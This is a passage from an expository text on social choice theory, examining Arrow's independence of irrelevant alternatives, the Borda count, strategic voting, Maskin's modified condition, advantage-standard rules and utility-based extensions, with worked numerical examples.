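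Requiring the rule to compare only some pairs of alternatives may not avoid the impossibility either. Suppose two parties each have at least two possible nominees. Voters will never choose between nominees of the same party, so the rule has to compare only nominees of different parties. Fishburn (1974), in *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom*, proves that an Arrow-type impossibility still holds for alternatives divided in this way. One of his variants requires only that strict social choices be acyclic.

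### Choosing without a ranking

Every rule so far derives society's choices from its preferences between pairs of alternatives. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls this requirement *fixity*, meaning that the social preference does not depend on which alternatives are available. He attributes Arrow's result mainly to the combination of fixity and independence. Without fixity, a society can choose separately from each set of alternatives, or menu.

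Kretz and Puppe give an example using the Borda count, with points calculated only for the alternatives on the menu. Seven people have these orderings:

- Two people: x, y, z
- Two people: z, x, y
- Three people: y, z, x

If each person gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third, y gets 15 points, z gets 14 and x gets 13, so society chooses y. But four people prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so society chooses x when only those two are available. No single social preference between x and y explains both choices. The method still satisfies Arrow's original Condition 3, because the choice from each menu depends only on how people rank the alternatives on that menu.

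This version of the Borda count treats everyone alike, gives nobody a veto and always makes a choice. But it is path dependent, meaning that the outcome can depend on how the choice is split into separate votes. If the group first chooses between x and y and then puts the winner against z, x wins the first vote by 4 to 3 and z wins the second by 5 to 2. If the group considers all three at once, it chooses y, which five of the seven people prefer to z. Whoever decides which options are compared at each stage can therefore control the outcome, which was the problem Arrow raised in his reply to Buchanan.

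Choices follow from a preference between pairs if they satisfy two conditions. *Contraction consistency* requires that an alternative chosen from a menu still be chosen when other alternatives are removed. The Borda example violates this condition because y loses to x once z is removed. *Expansion consistency* requires that an alternative chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the two combined.

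Kretz and Puppe study what must be given up to satisfy each condition when individuals' choices, like society's, need not follow from an ordering. Their independence condition is stronger than Arrow's. It requires that whether society can choose x from a menu depends only on which individuals would choose x from that menu. They also require that added support never hurts an alternative.

| Consistency required of individual and social choices | Rules that remain |
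|---|---|
| Contraction and expansion consistency | Dictatorship |
| Expansion consistency alone, with at least four alternatives | Dictatorship on every menu except the one with all the alternatives |
| Path independence | Oligarchy |
| None | Quota rules become possible |

The first row is compatible with the two-thirds rule because Kretz and Puppe's independence condition is stronger than Arrow's and they let individuals choose less consistently. Under a quota rule, society can choose an alternative from a menu if enough individuals would choose it from that menu. Contraction consistency is compatible with some of these quotas.

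In the path-independent case, each individual's choices are the favourites of one or more strict orderings, as if the person had several selves. The group chooses every option that is a favourite of any of the oligarchs' selves. If each oligarch has a single ordering, the group's choice from any menu is the set of the oligarchs' favourites, with no way to decide among them.

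## What independence of irrelevant alternatives requires and why Arrow imposed it

Rules that give up Social Ordering but keep Independence mostly lead to dictators, vetoes or frequent ties, so Independence is the next condition to question. It is also the most disputed of the five. The economist Eric Maskin, in *A Modified Version of Arrow’s IIA Condition*, finds it hard to object to Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto or Non-Dictatorship, but thinks Independence is much less obviously right. Independence is difficult to discuss partly because people use its name for several different requirements.

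### Three requirements with one name

Arrow's original Condition 3 concerns society's choice from any set of alternatives, and the pairwise version now standard concerns its ranking of any two. Both require the result to stay the same when those alternatives are fixed and only people's preferences about other things change. A third requirement, *consistency under removal*, holds preferences fixed and requires society's choice to stay the same when an alternative it did not choose is removed. Social Ordering already covers this requirement if society always chooses from a single social ordering, because removing one alternative from a ranking does not reorder the rest.

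Arrow concluded that any method that satisfies Independence is, in a general sense, a kind of voting. The social ranking of x and y depends only on who prefers x, who prefers y and who is indifferent. This greatly reduces the number of possible rules. Three people can order three alternatives in 2,197 ways, but they can rank any one pair in only 27 ways. Since there are three pairs, specifying the social ranking in 81 cases determines the whole rule.

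Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, divides the condition into three parts. The social ordering of a set of alternatives must depend only on individual tastes ("individualism"), only on people's orderings ("ordinalism"), and not on anything outside the set ("localism"). Arrow's definition of a social welfare function already restricts its inputs to individual orderings, so Independence adds localism. The political scientist Gerry Mackie makes a similar point in *Is democracy meaningless?*, a chapter of his book *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argues that the definition of a social welfare function already excludes direct measures of how strongly people prefer one thing to another, although people often attribute this exclusion to Independence. Independence goes further, he says, by excluding some of the information in the orderings themselves.

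Independence allows society to consider things other than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two possible transfers of money from Peter to Paul. In the first, Peter is very rich and Paul is destitute, and in the second their positions are reversed. Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both. Society can approve the first and reject the second without violating Independence, because the condition applies to each pair of alternatives separately. Only a stronger condition, which the encyclopedia calls strong neutrality, would require society to treat the two cases alike.

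### The dead candidate

Arrow explained the condition with an example of an election in which voters rank all the candidates and then one candidate dies. He thought that officials should cross the dead candidate's name off every ballot and work out the winner from the remaining names. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day.

Arrow illustrated this with the Borda count and the four-candidate ballots seen earlier, in which persons 1 and 2 rank the candidates x, y, z, w and person 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. The table also shows what happens when y is removed.

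| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four candidates, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| y removed, with 3, 2 and 1 points | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |
| y kept but moved to the bottom of every ballot, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

With all four candidates, x wins. If y dies and officials recount the ballots without y, x and z tie. Arrow thought this was especially hard to accept because all three voters prefer x to y.

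The recount violates consistency under removal, but it satisfies Condition 3, as does any Borda count that uses only the available alternatives. The violation of Independence is in the last row, where y stays in the race and the ballots change.

In 1973 the philosopher Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's story of a candidate who dies after the ballots are cast also fails to illustrate the condition, since we naturally imagine that everyone's preferences stay the same and one candidate becomes unavailable. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

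There is a good case for the principle behind the story, even though the recount does not illustrate it. If officials should look only at the ballots with y crossed off, then any two sets of ballots that look the same after the crossing-off must give the same result. That is Condition 3 applied to the surviving candidates. Arrow also wanted the result to come from a single ordering of all the candidates, which would still be valid after a death. The Borda count can meet either demand but not both:

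- If officials calculate the points once, before the death, x still beats z by 10 to 8 afterwards. But z is behind only because persons 1 and 2 ranked y above it.
- If officials recalculate the points after the death, y has no influence. But x now ties with z, so the result no longer comes from the original ordering.

Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, considers another way to connect the story with Independence, by supposing that people's preferences depend on what is available. In an example he adapts from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses steak over spaghetti as the safer option. On hearing that the restaurant also serves lobster, the diner takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and chooses spaghetti. The lobster affects the choice, even though the diner does not order it, by changing the diner's ranking of steak and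 spaghetti. But Independence applies only when such rankings stay the same.

### Unattainable and unobservable alternatives

Arrow ended his 1950 article with a different kind of argument. Suppose there are only two goods, bread and wine, and everyone agrees on a fair distribution in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". He acknowledged that this was a value judgment. He also thought Independence was more doubtful when individual orderings represent tastes for one's own consumption, as they do here, than when they represent values.

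In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow instead argued that independence keeps social judgments from depending on information that nobody can get. Economists can in principle observe people's preferences among available alternatives by watching what they choose, but not their preferences among alternatives that society could never have.

Hansson objected that both arguments show at most that society should ignore unavailable alternatives when it chooses from the available set. Condition 3 applies to every set, including sets much smaller than the available one. If x, y and z are all available, people's preferences about z can be observed and do not conflict with reality, yet Independence still forbids society to use them in ranking x against y. The argument from observation also does not fit the dead candidate, since the voters had already ranked that candidate on their ballots.

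A defender of Arrow could reply that nobody knows in advance which alternatives will be available. Any candidate might die, so the rule has to work for every possible set of survivors. But this uncertainty gives society a reason to ignore z only when z is gone. Society could use preferences about z while z is available and recalculate when it is not, as the recounted Borda count does. To rule that out, Arrow also needs society to choose from the same ordering whichever alternatives are available, so these arguments for Independence are only as strong as the case for Social Ordering.

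In 1952 the economist Ian Little questioned whether the social orderings at different profiles needed to be connected at all. If people's tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the change in one to correspond to the change in the other. This applies to Independence because Independence requires such a connection. The objection has less force for elections, where people want to know before they vote how a change in their ballots could affect the result.

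### Spoilers and strength of preference

Maskin thinks the best argument for Independence is that it prevents *vote-splitting*, in which similar candidates divide their supporters and let a less popular rival win. He illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries, using invented percentages.

| Share of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Cruz | Trump, Kasich, Cruz |
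| 35% | Cruz, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Cruz |
| 25% | Kasich, Trump, Cruz | Kasich, Trump, Cruz |

Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins, which is Trump in the first profile, with 40%, and Kasich in the second, with 60%. But no voter changes their ranking of Trump and Kasich between the profiles, and 60% prefer Kasich in both. Trump wins the first only because Cruz takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. A runoff between the top two would still elect Trump in the first profile, because Kasich is eliminated and Trump then beats Cruz by 65% to 35%.

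Independence rules out plurality rule and the runoff, but it also rules out methods that handle this example well, such as the Borda count. With 100 voters and 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, the Borda count puts Kasich ahead of Trump by 225 to 205 in the first profile and by 260 to 240 in the second. Maskin concludes that Independence is too strict and proposes a modified version that the Borda count satisfies.

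Maskin's main complaint is that Independence excludes evidence about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Suppose 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. Under the Borda count, x beats y by 245 points to 210. If the first group changes its ranking to x, y, z, then y beats x by 255 to 245. This violates Independence, since nobody has changed their ranking of x and y. But a supporter of the Borda count can argue that the first group's original ranking, with z between x and y, suggests a large gap between the two, which may be smaller once the group puts z last. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, he calls Arrow's condition "unjustifiably stringent" for excluding such evidence.

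The evidence is weak, though, because a voter who thinks that x, z and y are almost equally good submits the same ballot as one who adores x and detests y. The gap in points also depends on who else is running. If five candidates much like z joined the race, the first group might put all of them between x and y, which would add five points per voter to the gap even though nobody's preference for x over y had grown stronger. Arrow excluded this kind of evidence deliberately. He wrote that his conditions prevent comparisons of utility between people, whether by direct measurement or "by comparison with other alternative social states".

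Mackie objects that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush and Al Gore were the main candidates and Ralph Nader ran for the Green Party. Most people would agree that society's ranking of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But Independence also requires that this ranking not depend on what they think of Nader. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Mackie's argument, Nader was on the ballot and a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense. Voters' preferences about him were also as easy to observe as any others.

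The same election can be used to support Independence. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency, and many people complained that Nader had cost Gore the state. Their complaint assumes that support for Nader should not affect the result between Bush and Gore. Mackie's point still stands, because someone can object to Nader's effect under plurality rule and still think a better rule would take preferences about him into account. Whether a rule should do so depends largely on whether a voter's ranking of Nader is evidence of how strongly they prefer Gore to Bush.

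Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, reports that almost all the subjects in experiments by Davies and colleagues (2006) rejected Independence when they faced concrete cases. He names Keith Dowding as a defender of the condition. The experiments count against the view that Independence is self-evident, but they do not refute the arguments about vote-splitting or manipulation.

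### Strategic voting

A vote is *strategic* if the voter misreports their preferences to get a better result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example for the Borda count with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points:

- Voter 1: A, B, C, D
- Voters 2 and 3: B, A, C, D

B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if voter 1 falsely ranks B last, B's total falls to 9 and A wins. Voter 1 can do this only because the Borda count violates Independence. Moving B below C and D changes the result between A and B, although voter 1 still ranks A above B.

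According to Blin, the French Academy of Sciences adopted Borda's method for its own elections, and Condorcet, a member, pointed out how easy it was to manipulate. Borda replied that his system was only for honest men. Condorcet preferred to treat a ranking of x, y and z as three separate statements (x is better than y, y is better than z, and x is better than z) and to settle each by the votes on that pair alone, which is in effect Independence. Blin argues that Condorcet wanted to prevent manipulation, but that is partly an interpretation, since Condorcet described his aim as finding the true social preference.

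Arrow set strategic voting aside and assumed that the rule receives people's real orderings. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that strategic voting is closely connected to Arrow's problem. They studied rules that pick a single winner at every profile. Such a rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ordering.

**The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.** If voters may have any orderings and at least three alternatives can win, then every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

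One way to prove this is to turn a strategy-proof rule into a social ordering and apply Arrow's theorem. Assume for simplicity that nobody is indifferent between alternatives and that every alternative can win. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. The winner must be x or y, because a strategy-proof rule of this kind never picks an alternative z if everyone prefers x to z. For the same reason, x wins if everyone prefers x to y, so Weak Pareto holds.

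A strategy-proof rule also satisfies independence. Suppose the winner depended on how voters rank the alternatives below x and y. Then at some profile, one voter could switch the winner from x to y by rearranging the lower part of their ballot. If this voter prefers y, they gain by rearranging the ballot when the original is honest, and if they prefer x, they gain by undoing the change when the rearranged ballot is honest. Either way the rule is not strategy-proof, so the comparison can depend only on how voters rank x and y.

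The comparisons cannot form a cycle either. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If we move all three to the top of every ballot, keeping their order, one of them wins, say x. We then lower y to third place on each ballot in turn. This never moves anything above x, so if a voter's change made x lose, that voter would gain either by making the change or by undoing it. So x still wins, which means x beats z, contradicting the assumption that z beats x. The comparisons therefore give a social ordering that meets all of Arrow's conditions except Non-Dictatorship. By his theorem it has a dictator, and the original rule always picks that person's favourite.

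Blin regards the connection between Independence and strategy-proofness as the strongest reason for requiring Independence, since hardly anyone could object to a rule being strategy-proof. He cites Satterthwaite's finding that strategy-proof rules correspond one to one with social welfare functions that satisfy the Pareto condition and Independence. Iain McLean likewise argues that voting methods that violate Independence are grossly manipulable.

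But when voters may have any orderings and three or more alternatives can win, the only rules in this correspondence are dictatorships, so keeping Independence cannot make a democratic rule strategy-proof. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Independence, yet voters can still manipulate it at Condorcet's profile. Suppose the group votes first between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, C wins, which is the worst outcome for person 1, who ranks A first, B second and C third. If person 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then beats C.

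When preferences are single-peaked, Independence and strategy-proofness can both be satisfied without a dictator. Suppose an odd number of voters each name a favourite point on a line, and the median wins. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can change the result only by naming a point to the median's right, which moves the winner further from their favourite. The median is also the top alternative in the majority's ordering, and that ordering satisfies Independence.

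## Weaker independence conditions and the rules they allow

When people may have any preferences, keeping Independence does not protect a democratic rule from strategic voting, so giving up part of it may be a smaller loss than it first seems. A weaker condition would let some preferences about third alternatives affect how society ranks x and y and exclude others, but it is difficult to decide which ones should count.

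### Counting the alternatives in between

Maskin would let society count how many alternatives each person puts between x and y. Under his modified condition, society must rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person:

- ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, and
- puts the same number of other alternatives between them in both.

Without the second requirement, this would be Arrow's Independence.

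Maskin's reason is that the number of alternatives ranked between x and y is evidence of how strongly a person prefers x to y. Suppose an observer knows someone's ranking of x, y and z but nothing else that distinguishes the three, meaning that the person's utilities come from a probability distribution that stays the same if the alternatives swap names. The observer then expects the same utilities for first, second and third place whichever alternatives occupy them, say 10, 6 and 1. The expected gap between x and y is 9 if z is between them, 4 if z is below both, and 5 if z is above both. The gap is always largest when z is in between. But the observer can't tell in general whether it is larger with z above both or below both, because the 4 and the 5 could just as well be the other way round.

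Maskin proved that, if individuals are never indifferent, the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies Unrestricted Domain, his modified condition, *ranking consistency* and versions of May's three conditions (anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness) for more than two alternatives. Ranking consistency means that if the rule gives several separate groups the same social ranking, with no ties, the top alternative in that ranking also comes top when the groups are combined.

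A rule is continuous if, whenever it ranks x at least as high as y at every profile in a sequence, it also does so at any profile the sequence approaches. Weak Pareto and Non-Dictatorship follow from the other conditions.

Condorcet's profile shows where the Borda points come from. Suppose a third of the people have the ranking x, y, z, a third have y, z, x, and a third have z, x, y. If society prefers x to y, then by neutrality it must prefer y to z after we rename x as y, y as z and z as x. The renamed profile has the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by anonymity society also prefers y to z at the original profile. Renaming again gives z over x, which completes a cycle. The same argument rules out a preference for y over x, so x and y must tie.

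At this profile, two-thirds of the people put x one place above y, and one-third put y two places above x. The result is a tie, so a two-place preference counts twice as much as a one-place preference, as it does in the Borda count. Maskin points out that his conditions together produce a comparison between people, although none of them mentions such comparisons.

His proof treats the voters as a continuum, like the points on a line, so a profile consists of proportions instead of numbers of people. If support then shifts gradually from x to y under a continuous rule, the two must tie exactly at some point. The proof shows that every Borda tie is also a tie under the rule in question. A finite electorate may not have the ties this requires, since four people, for example, cannot divide into thirds. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*,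 extended the result to finitely many voters. In place of continuity, they required that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in people's preferences.

### A rule that is not the Borda count

With three alternatives, ranking consistency turns out to matter. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed a different rule that satisfies the modified condition, anonymity, neutrality and Weak Pareto. It sorts the six possible rankings into two families:

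- x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y
- x, z, y; z, y, x; and y, x, z

The rule calculates Borda points within each family, then multiplies them by 2 plus that family's share of the voters. The following profile of 31 voters fits the numbers in Gendler's example, where first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for x | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | x, y, z | 38 | 19 |
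| 8 | y, z, x | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | y, x, z | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 42 | 43 |

The Borda count puts y ahead by one point, because x leads by 3 points among the 27 voters in the first family and y leads by 4 among the other four voters. Gendler's rule multiplies x's lead by 2 + 27/31, which gives about 8.6, and y's lead by 2 + 4/31, which gives about 8.5, so it puts x ahead.

The rule satisfies the modified condition because, with only three alternatives, the order of x and y and the distance between them determine which family a ranking belongs to. Maskin acknowledges that such a rule meets all his conditions except ranking consistency.

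A companion paper, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler 2024), proves that with finitely many voters and four or more alternatives, only the Borda count, its exact reverse and a permanent tie satisfy the modified condition, Unrestricted Domain, anonymity and neutrality. Adding Weak Pareto leaves only the Borda count, without assuming continuity or ranking consistency. The case for the Borda count therefore depends heavily on whether the number of alternatives a voter ranks between two others measures how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

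### Whether position measures intensity

Maskin's argument assumes an observer who cannot tell the alternatives apart. He defends this assumption by supposing that society adopts its rule long before it knows what the alternatives will be. But whoever later draws up the list will know what they are, and the choice of which ones to include affects the count.

Suppose society has to choose a tax rate and decide whether a road will run north or south of a town. Person 1 cares first about low taxes and only then about having the road in the north. Person 2 cares first about having the road in the north and only then about low taxes. Let x be a low tax with the southern road, and y a high tax with the northern road. If these are the only two tax rates, the four alternatives are ranked like this:

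- Person 1: low and north, **x**, **y**, high and south
- Person 2: low and north, **y**, **x**, high and south

The Borda count ranks x and y equally. If a medium tax rate is added, both medium-tax alternatives fall between x and y in person 1's ranking, so person 1 now puts x three places above y. Neither falls between them in person 2's ranking, so person 2 still puts y one place above x. The Borda count now ranks x above y, although neither person's feelings about x or y have changed. Person 1 has gained influence only because taxes come in more degrees than roads do. This is a serious problem for welfare economics, where someone has to decide how finely to describe each possible state of society.

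Maskin's claim that his condition prevents candidates from spoiling elections also has a limit. He defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result between two others when some voters move that candidate from the bottom of their rankings to the top. The modified condition rules this out, because such a move does not change the number of candidates between the other two. But a candidate can also enter the race in the middle of voters' rankings. In the earlier example, x wins the Borda count when 45% of voters have the ranking x, z, y and 55% have y, x, z. Without z, y would beat x by 55% to 45%. Supporters of y could reasonably call z a spoiler, even though every voter prefers x to z and no voter ranks z first.

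### Advantages and standards

Holliday and Kelley allow third alternatives a smaller role. In their advantage-standard model, these can cancel a social preference for y over x, but they can never turn it into a preference for x over y. The model compares two quantities:

- The *advantage* of x over y depends only on how people rank x and y. It could be the majority margin, which is the number of people who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. The advantage of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign.
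- The *standard* that x must exceed depends on everything else in the profile, and it is never negative.

Society prefers x to y exactly when x's advantage exceeds the standard. Every rule that satisfies Independence fits the model, because its standard can be zero in every profile.

Two profiles show why the standard might vary:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z is last for everyone | x, y, z | y, x, z | x, y, z |
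| Condorcet's profile | x, y, z | y, z, x | z, x, y |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer x to y in both profiles, and person 2 prefers y to x, so independence requires society to rank x and y the same way in both. When everyone puts z last, society has good reason to follow the majority and prefer x. At Condorcet's profile, a rule that treats all people equally and all alternatives equally cannot rank x above y without creating a cycle. Holliday and Kelley let the two rankings differ. They say x has the same advantage over y in both profiles but must meet a higher standard in Condorcet's.

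If x has a positive advantage over y, then y has a negative advantage over x, which cannot exceed any standard. Two profiles that agree on x and y therefore cannot produce opposite strict social preferences between x and y. Baigent proposed this requirement in 1987. The Borda count violates it, because moving only z in the individual orderings can change the social ordering from x above y to y above x.

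Holliday and Kelley proved that a rule fits their model exactly when it meets Baigent's requirement and a second one, *orderability*. Orderability means that the possible patterns of support for x against y have a single order of strength, however people rank the other alternatives. Without it, the same change in how people rank x and y could help x in one context and hurt it in another.

If society must have a full ordering, Baigent's requirement still leads to a result like Arrow's. With at least four alternatives, the requirement and Weak Pareto together imply a *weak dictator*, someone whose strict preferences society never reverses, though it may rank the two alternatives as tied. Holliday and Kelley therefore relax Social Ordering as well.

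### Three rules that fit the model

Holliday and Kelley describe three rules that have no dictator and give nobody a veto. All three use the majority margin as the advantage.

- *Gillies covering.* Society prefers x to y if a majority does and every alternative that beats x also beats y. If some alternative beats x but not y, the standard is the total number of voters, which no margin can exceed.
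- *Ranked Pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. Society accepts majority preferences one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- *Split Cycle*, which Holliday studied with Eric Pacuit. Society finds the smallest margin in each majority cycle, discards those majority preferences and keeps the rest.

Gillies covering always gives a transitive social preference, but it can leave pairs unranked. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle guarantee only an acyclic preference.

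Suppose four people have the ranking x, y, z, two have y, z, x, and three have z, x, y. Majorities prefer x to y by a margin of 5, y to z by 3, and z to x by 1. Gillies covering gives no social preference between any two of them. It does not rank x above y, because z beats x but does not beat y, and the other two pairs fail in the same way. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle both discard the majority preference for z over x, which leaves x as the only unbeaten alternative.

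Society then prefers x to y and y to z, but not x to z. Adding a preference for x over z would make the result transitive, but it would break Baigent's requirement. If the two people with the ranking y, z, x changed it to z, y, x, then z would beat both x and y, so society would prefer z to x even though nobody had changed their ranking of those two.

The rules can also give different results. Suppose there are four alternatives, and majorities prefer w to z by 11 votes, x to z by 9, z to y by 7, w to y by 5, y to x by 3 and x to w by 1.

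| Rule | Social preferences | Unbeaten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies covering | w over z | w, x, y |
| Split Cycle | w over z, x over z, z over y, w over y | w, x |
| Ranked Pairs | The same four, and x over w | x |

Gillies covering gives path-independent choices, as Arrow wanted, without the oligarchy that Gibbard found under full Independence. However, it often leaves several alternatives unbeaten.

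Split Cycle's strength is that an unbeaten alternative x stays unbeaten when another voter joins who ranks x first. The new voter reduces every other alternative's margin over x by one, and a single ballot can lower the standard for defeat by at most one. Under Ranked Pairs and Gillies covering, one extra ballot can lower the standard by more, so adding a voter who ranks the winner first can make it lose.

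None of this prevents strategic voting. In the example with nine people, the two whose true ranking is y, z, x get their worst outcome, x, under Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle. If they report z, y, x instead, they get z. The model also does little to determine how high the standard should be, so choosing between an indecisive rule and a decisive one requires further argument.

### Envy and indifference curves

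Another weaker version of Independence lets society consider fairness when it divides goods. Bengt Hansson and Elisha Pazner suggested the idea in the 1970s, and Marc Fleurbaey developed it under the name *weak independence*.

One common test of fairness is whether a division is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's share. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing ten apples and ten oranges. Each cares only about their own fruit and always wants more of it.

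| Division | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| x | 8 apples, 3 oranges | 2 apples, 7 oranges |
| y | 7 apples, 2 oranges | 3 apples, 8 oranges |

Ann gets more of both fruits in x, and Bob gets more of both in y. So Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y, whatever their tastes. But their tastes determine who envies whom:

- *Bob loves oranges.* Bob values an orange as much as two apples, and Ann values the fruits equally. In x, nobody is envious. In y, Ann envies Bob, because he has eleven pieces of fruit and she has nine.
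- *Ann loves apples.* Ann values an apple as much as two oranges, and Bob values the fruits equally. In x, Bob envies Ann, because she has eleven pieces and he has nine. In y, nobody is envious.

If fairness is to settle the disagreement, society should choose x when Bob loves oranges and y when Ann loves apples. Independence forbids this, because Ann's and Bob's rankings of x and y are the same in both cases. Bob envies Ann in x if he would prefer the division in which they swap shares, but that division is a third alternative. The advantage-standard model never allows such a reversal, so it doesn't help.

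Weak independence does allow it. An *indifference curve* consists of all the bundles of goods that a person finds equally good. Under weak independence, society must rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each person has the same ranking of x and y in both profiles, and also the same indifference curves through the bundles they get in x and in y. Bob's curve through his own bundle separates the bundles he likes more from those he likes less, so it shows whether he envies Ann.

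One rule this permits grew out of work by Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978. It measures each person's share by the fraction of all the fruit that the person would find exactly as good, then ranks divisions by the smallest of these fractions.

| | Ann in x | Bob in x | Ann in y | Bob in y | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob loves oranges | 55% | 53% | 45% | 63% | x |
| Ann loves apples | 63% | 45% | 53% | 55% | y |

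Since the rule compares numbers, it always gives an ordering. It satisfies Weak Pareto because if everyone prefers one division to another, everyone's fraction is larger, so the smallest fraction is larger too. Neither person is a dictator, since Bob loses in the first row and Ann in the second. The rule needs only people's rankings of bundles, not a measure of their satisfaction.

However, the result depends on the rule's yardstick. Suppose the rule measures each share by the number of oranges that the person would find equally good, instead of by a fraction of all the fruit. When Bob loves oranges, x is then worth 11 oranges to Ann and 8 to Bob, while y is worth 9 to Ann and 9.5 to Bob. The smaller number is 8 in x and 9 in y, so the rule now ranks y above x, even though Ann envies Bob in y. People's preferences do not determine which yardstick to use, so someone has to choose it.

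The rule also depends on how people rank bundles that perhaps nobody will ever receive, which is the kind of information Arrow wanted to avoid. Fleurbaey, Kotaro Suzumura and Koichi Tadenuma showed in 2005 that no rule can satisfy Weak Pareto and treat everyone alike if it uses only local information about preferences, meaning the rate at which each person would exchange a little of one good for another.

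In an election where voters are never indifferent between candidates, weak independence is equivalent to Independence, so Arrow's theorem applies again. The only candidate a voter finds exactly as good as x is x itself, so indifference curves add no information.

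## Adding utilities, interpersonal comparisons or grades

Every rule so far uses only rankings, even the rules that treat a ranking as evidence of how strongly someone prefers x to y. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that people could supply more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each person i in Sen's version has a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number Uᵢ(x) to every alternative x. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns each list of utility functions ⟨U₁, …, Uₙ⟩ into a social ordering.

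Arrow's conditions need only small changes to apply to utility functions. Unrestricted Domain requires the rule to accept every possible list of utility functions. Under Weak Pareto, society prefers x to y if everyone's utility is higher for x than for y. Under Independence, society ranks x and y the same way in two profiles if no one's utility for x or y differs between them.

### What the numbers mean

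The same temperature is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 degrees in Fahrenheit. Different numbers can likewise represent the same utility information, and Sen handled this with *invariance* conditions. Each condition specifies which changes to the numbers make no real difference, and requires the social ordering to stay the same under those changes. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares several of these conditions. In the table, φ stands for any strictly increasing function, a for any number and b for any positive number.

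| Kind of utility | Permitted change to Uᵢ | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(Uᵢ), with a different φ for each person | Whether person 1 prefers x to y |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ, with a different a and b for each person | Also whether person 1 gains more from one change than from another |
| Level-comparable | φ(Uᵢ), with the same φ for everyone | Whether person 1 is better off in x than person 2 is in y |
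| Unit-comparable | aᵢ + bUᵢ, with the same b for everyone | Whether person 1 gains more from a change than person 2 loses |
| Fully comparable | a + bUᵢ, with the same a and b for everyone | Both levels and gains |

The first row is Arrow's framework. When a condition permits more changes to the numbers, they carry less information and fewer rules can satisfy the condition.

### Why cardinal utility is not enough

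If utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, their sum depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for each person, as Arrow argued in his case against adding utilities. Suppose person 1 assigns 10 to x and 0 to y, and person 2 assigns 0 to x and 6 to y. Then x has the higher total, 10 to 6, but doubling person 2's numbers, which changes only their scale, gives y the higher total, 12 to 10.

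Other rules have the same problem. Independence lets the social ranking of x and y depend on only two numbers from each person, and a permitted change can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, dividing person 1's utilities by 10 and adding 2 turns 10 and 0 into 3 and 2. So the two numbers show only which alternative the person prefers. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that comparing one gain with another takes at least three measurements, and Independence excludes the third.

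Replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result if the utilities cannot be compared between people. Sen proved in 1970 that, in this case, no social welfare functional meets Arrow's conditions when there are a finite number of people and at least three alternatives.

One way around the arbitrary scales is to put everyone on the same scale, giving each person's worst alternative 0 and their best 1. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call the sum of these scores "relative utilitarianism". It violates Independence. In the example above, x and y tie with one point each. Adding an alternative z that both people consider worst, with a utility of −10 for person 1 and −2 for person 2, changes how each person's utilities are scaled and can break the tie.

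| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, original utilities | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Person 2, original utilities | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Person 1, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
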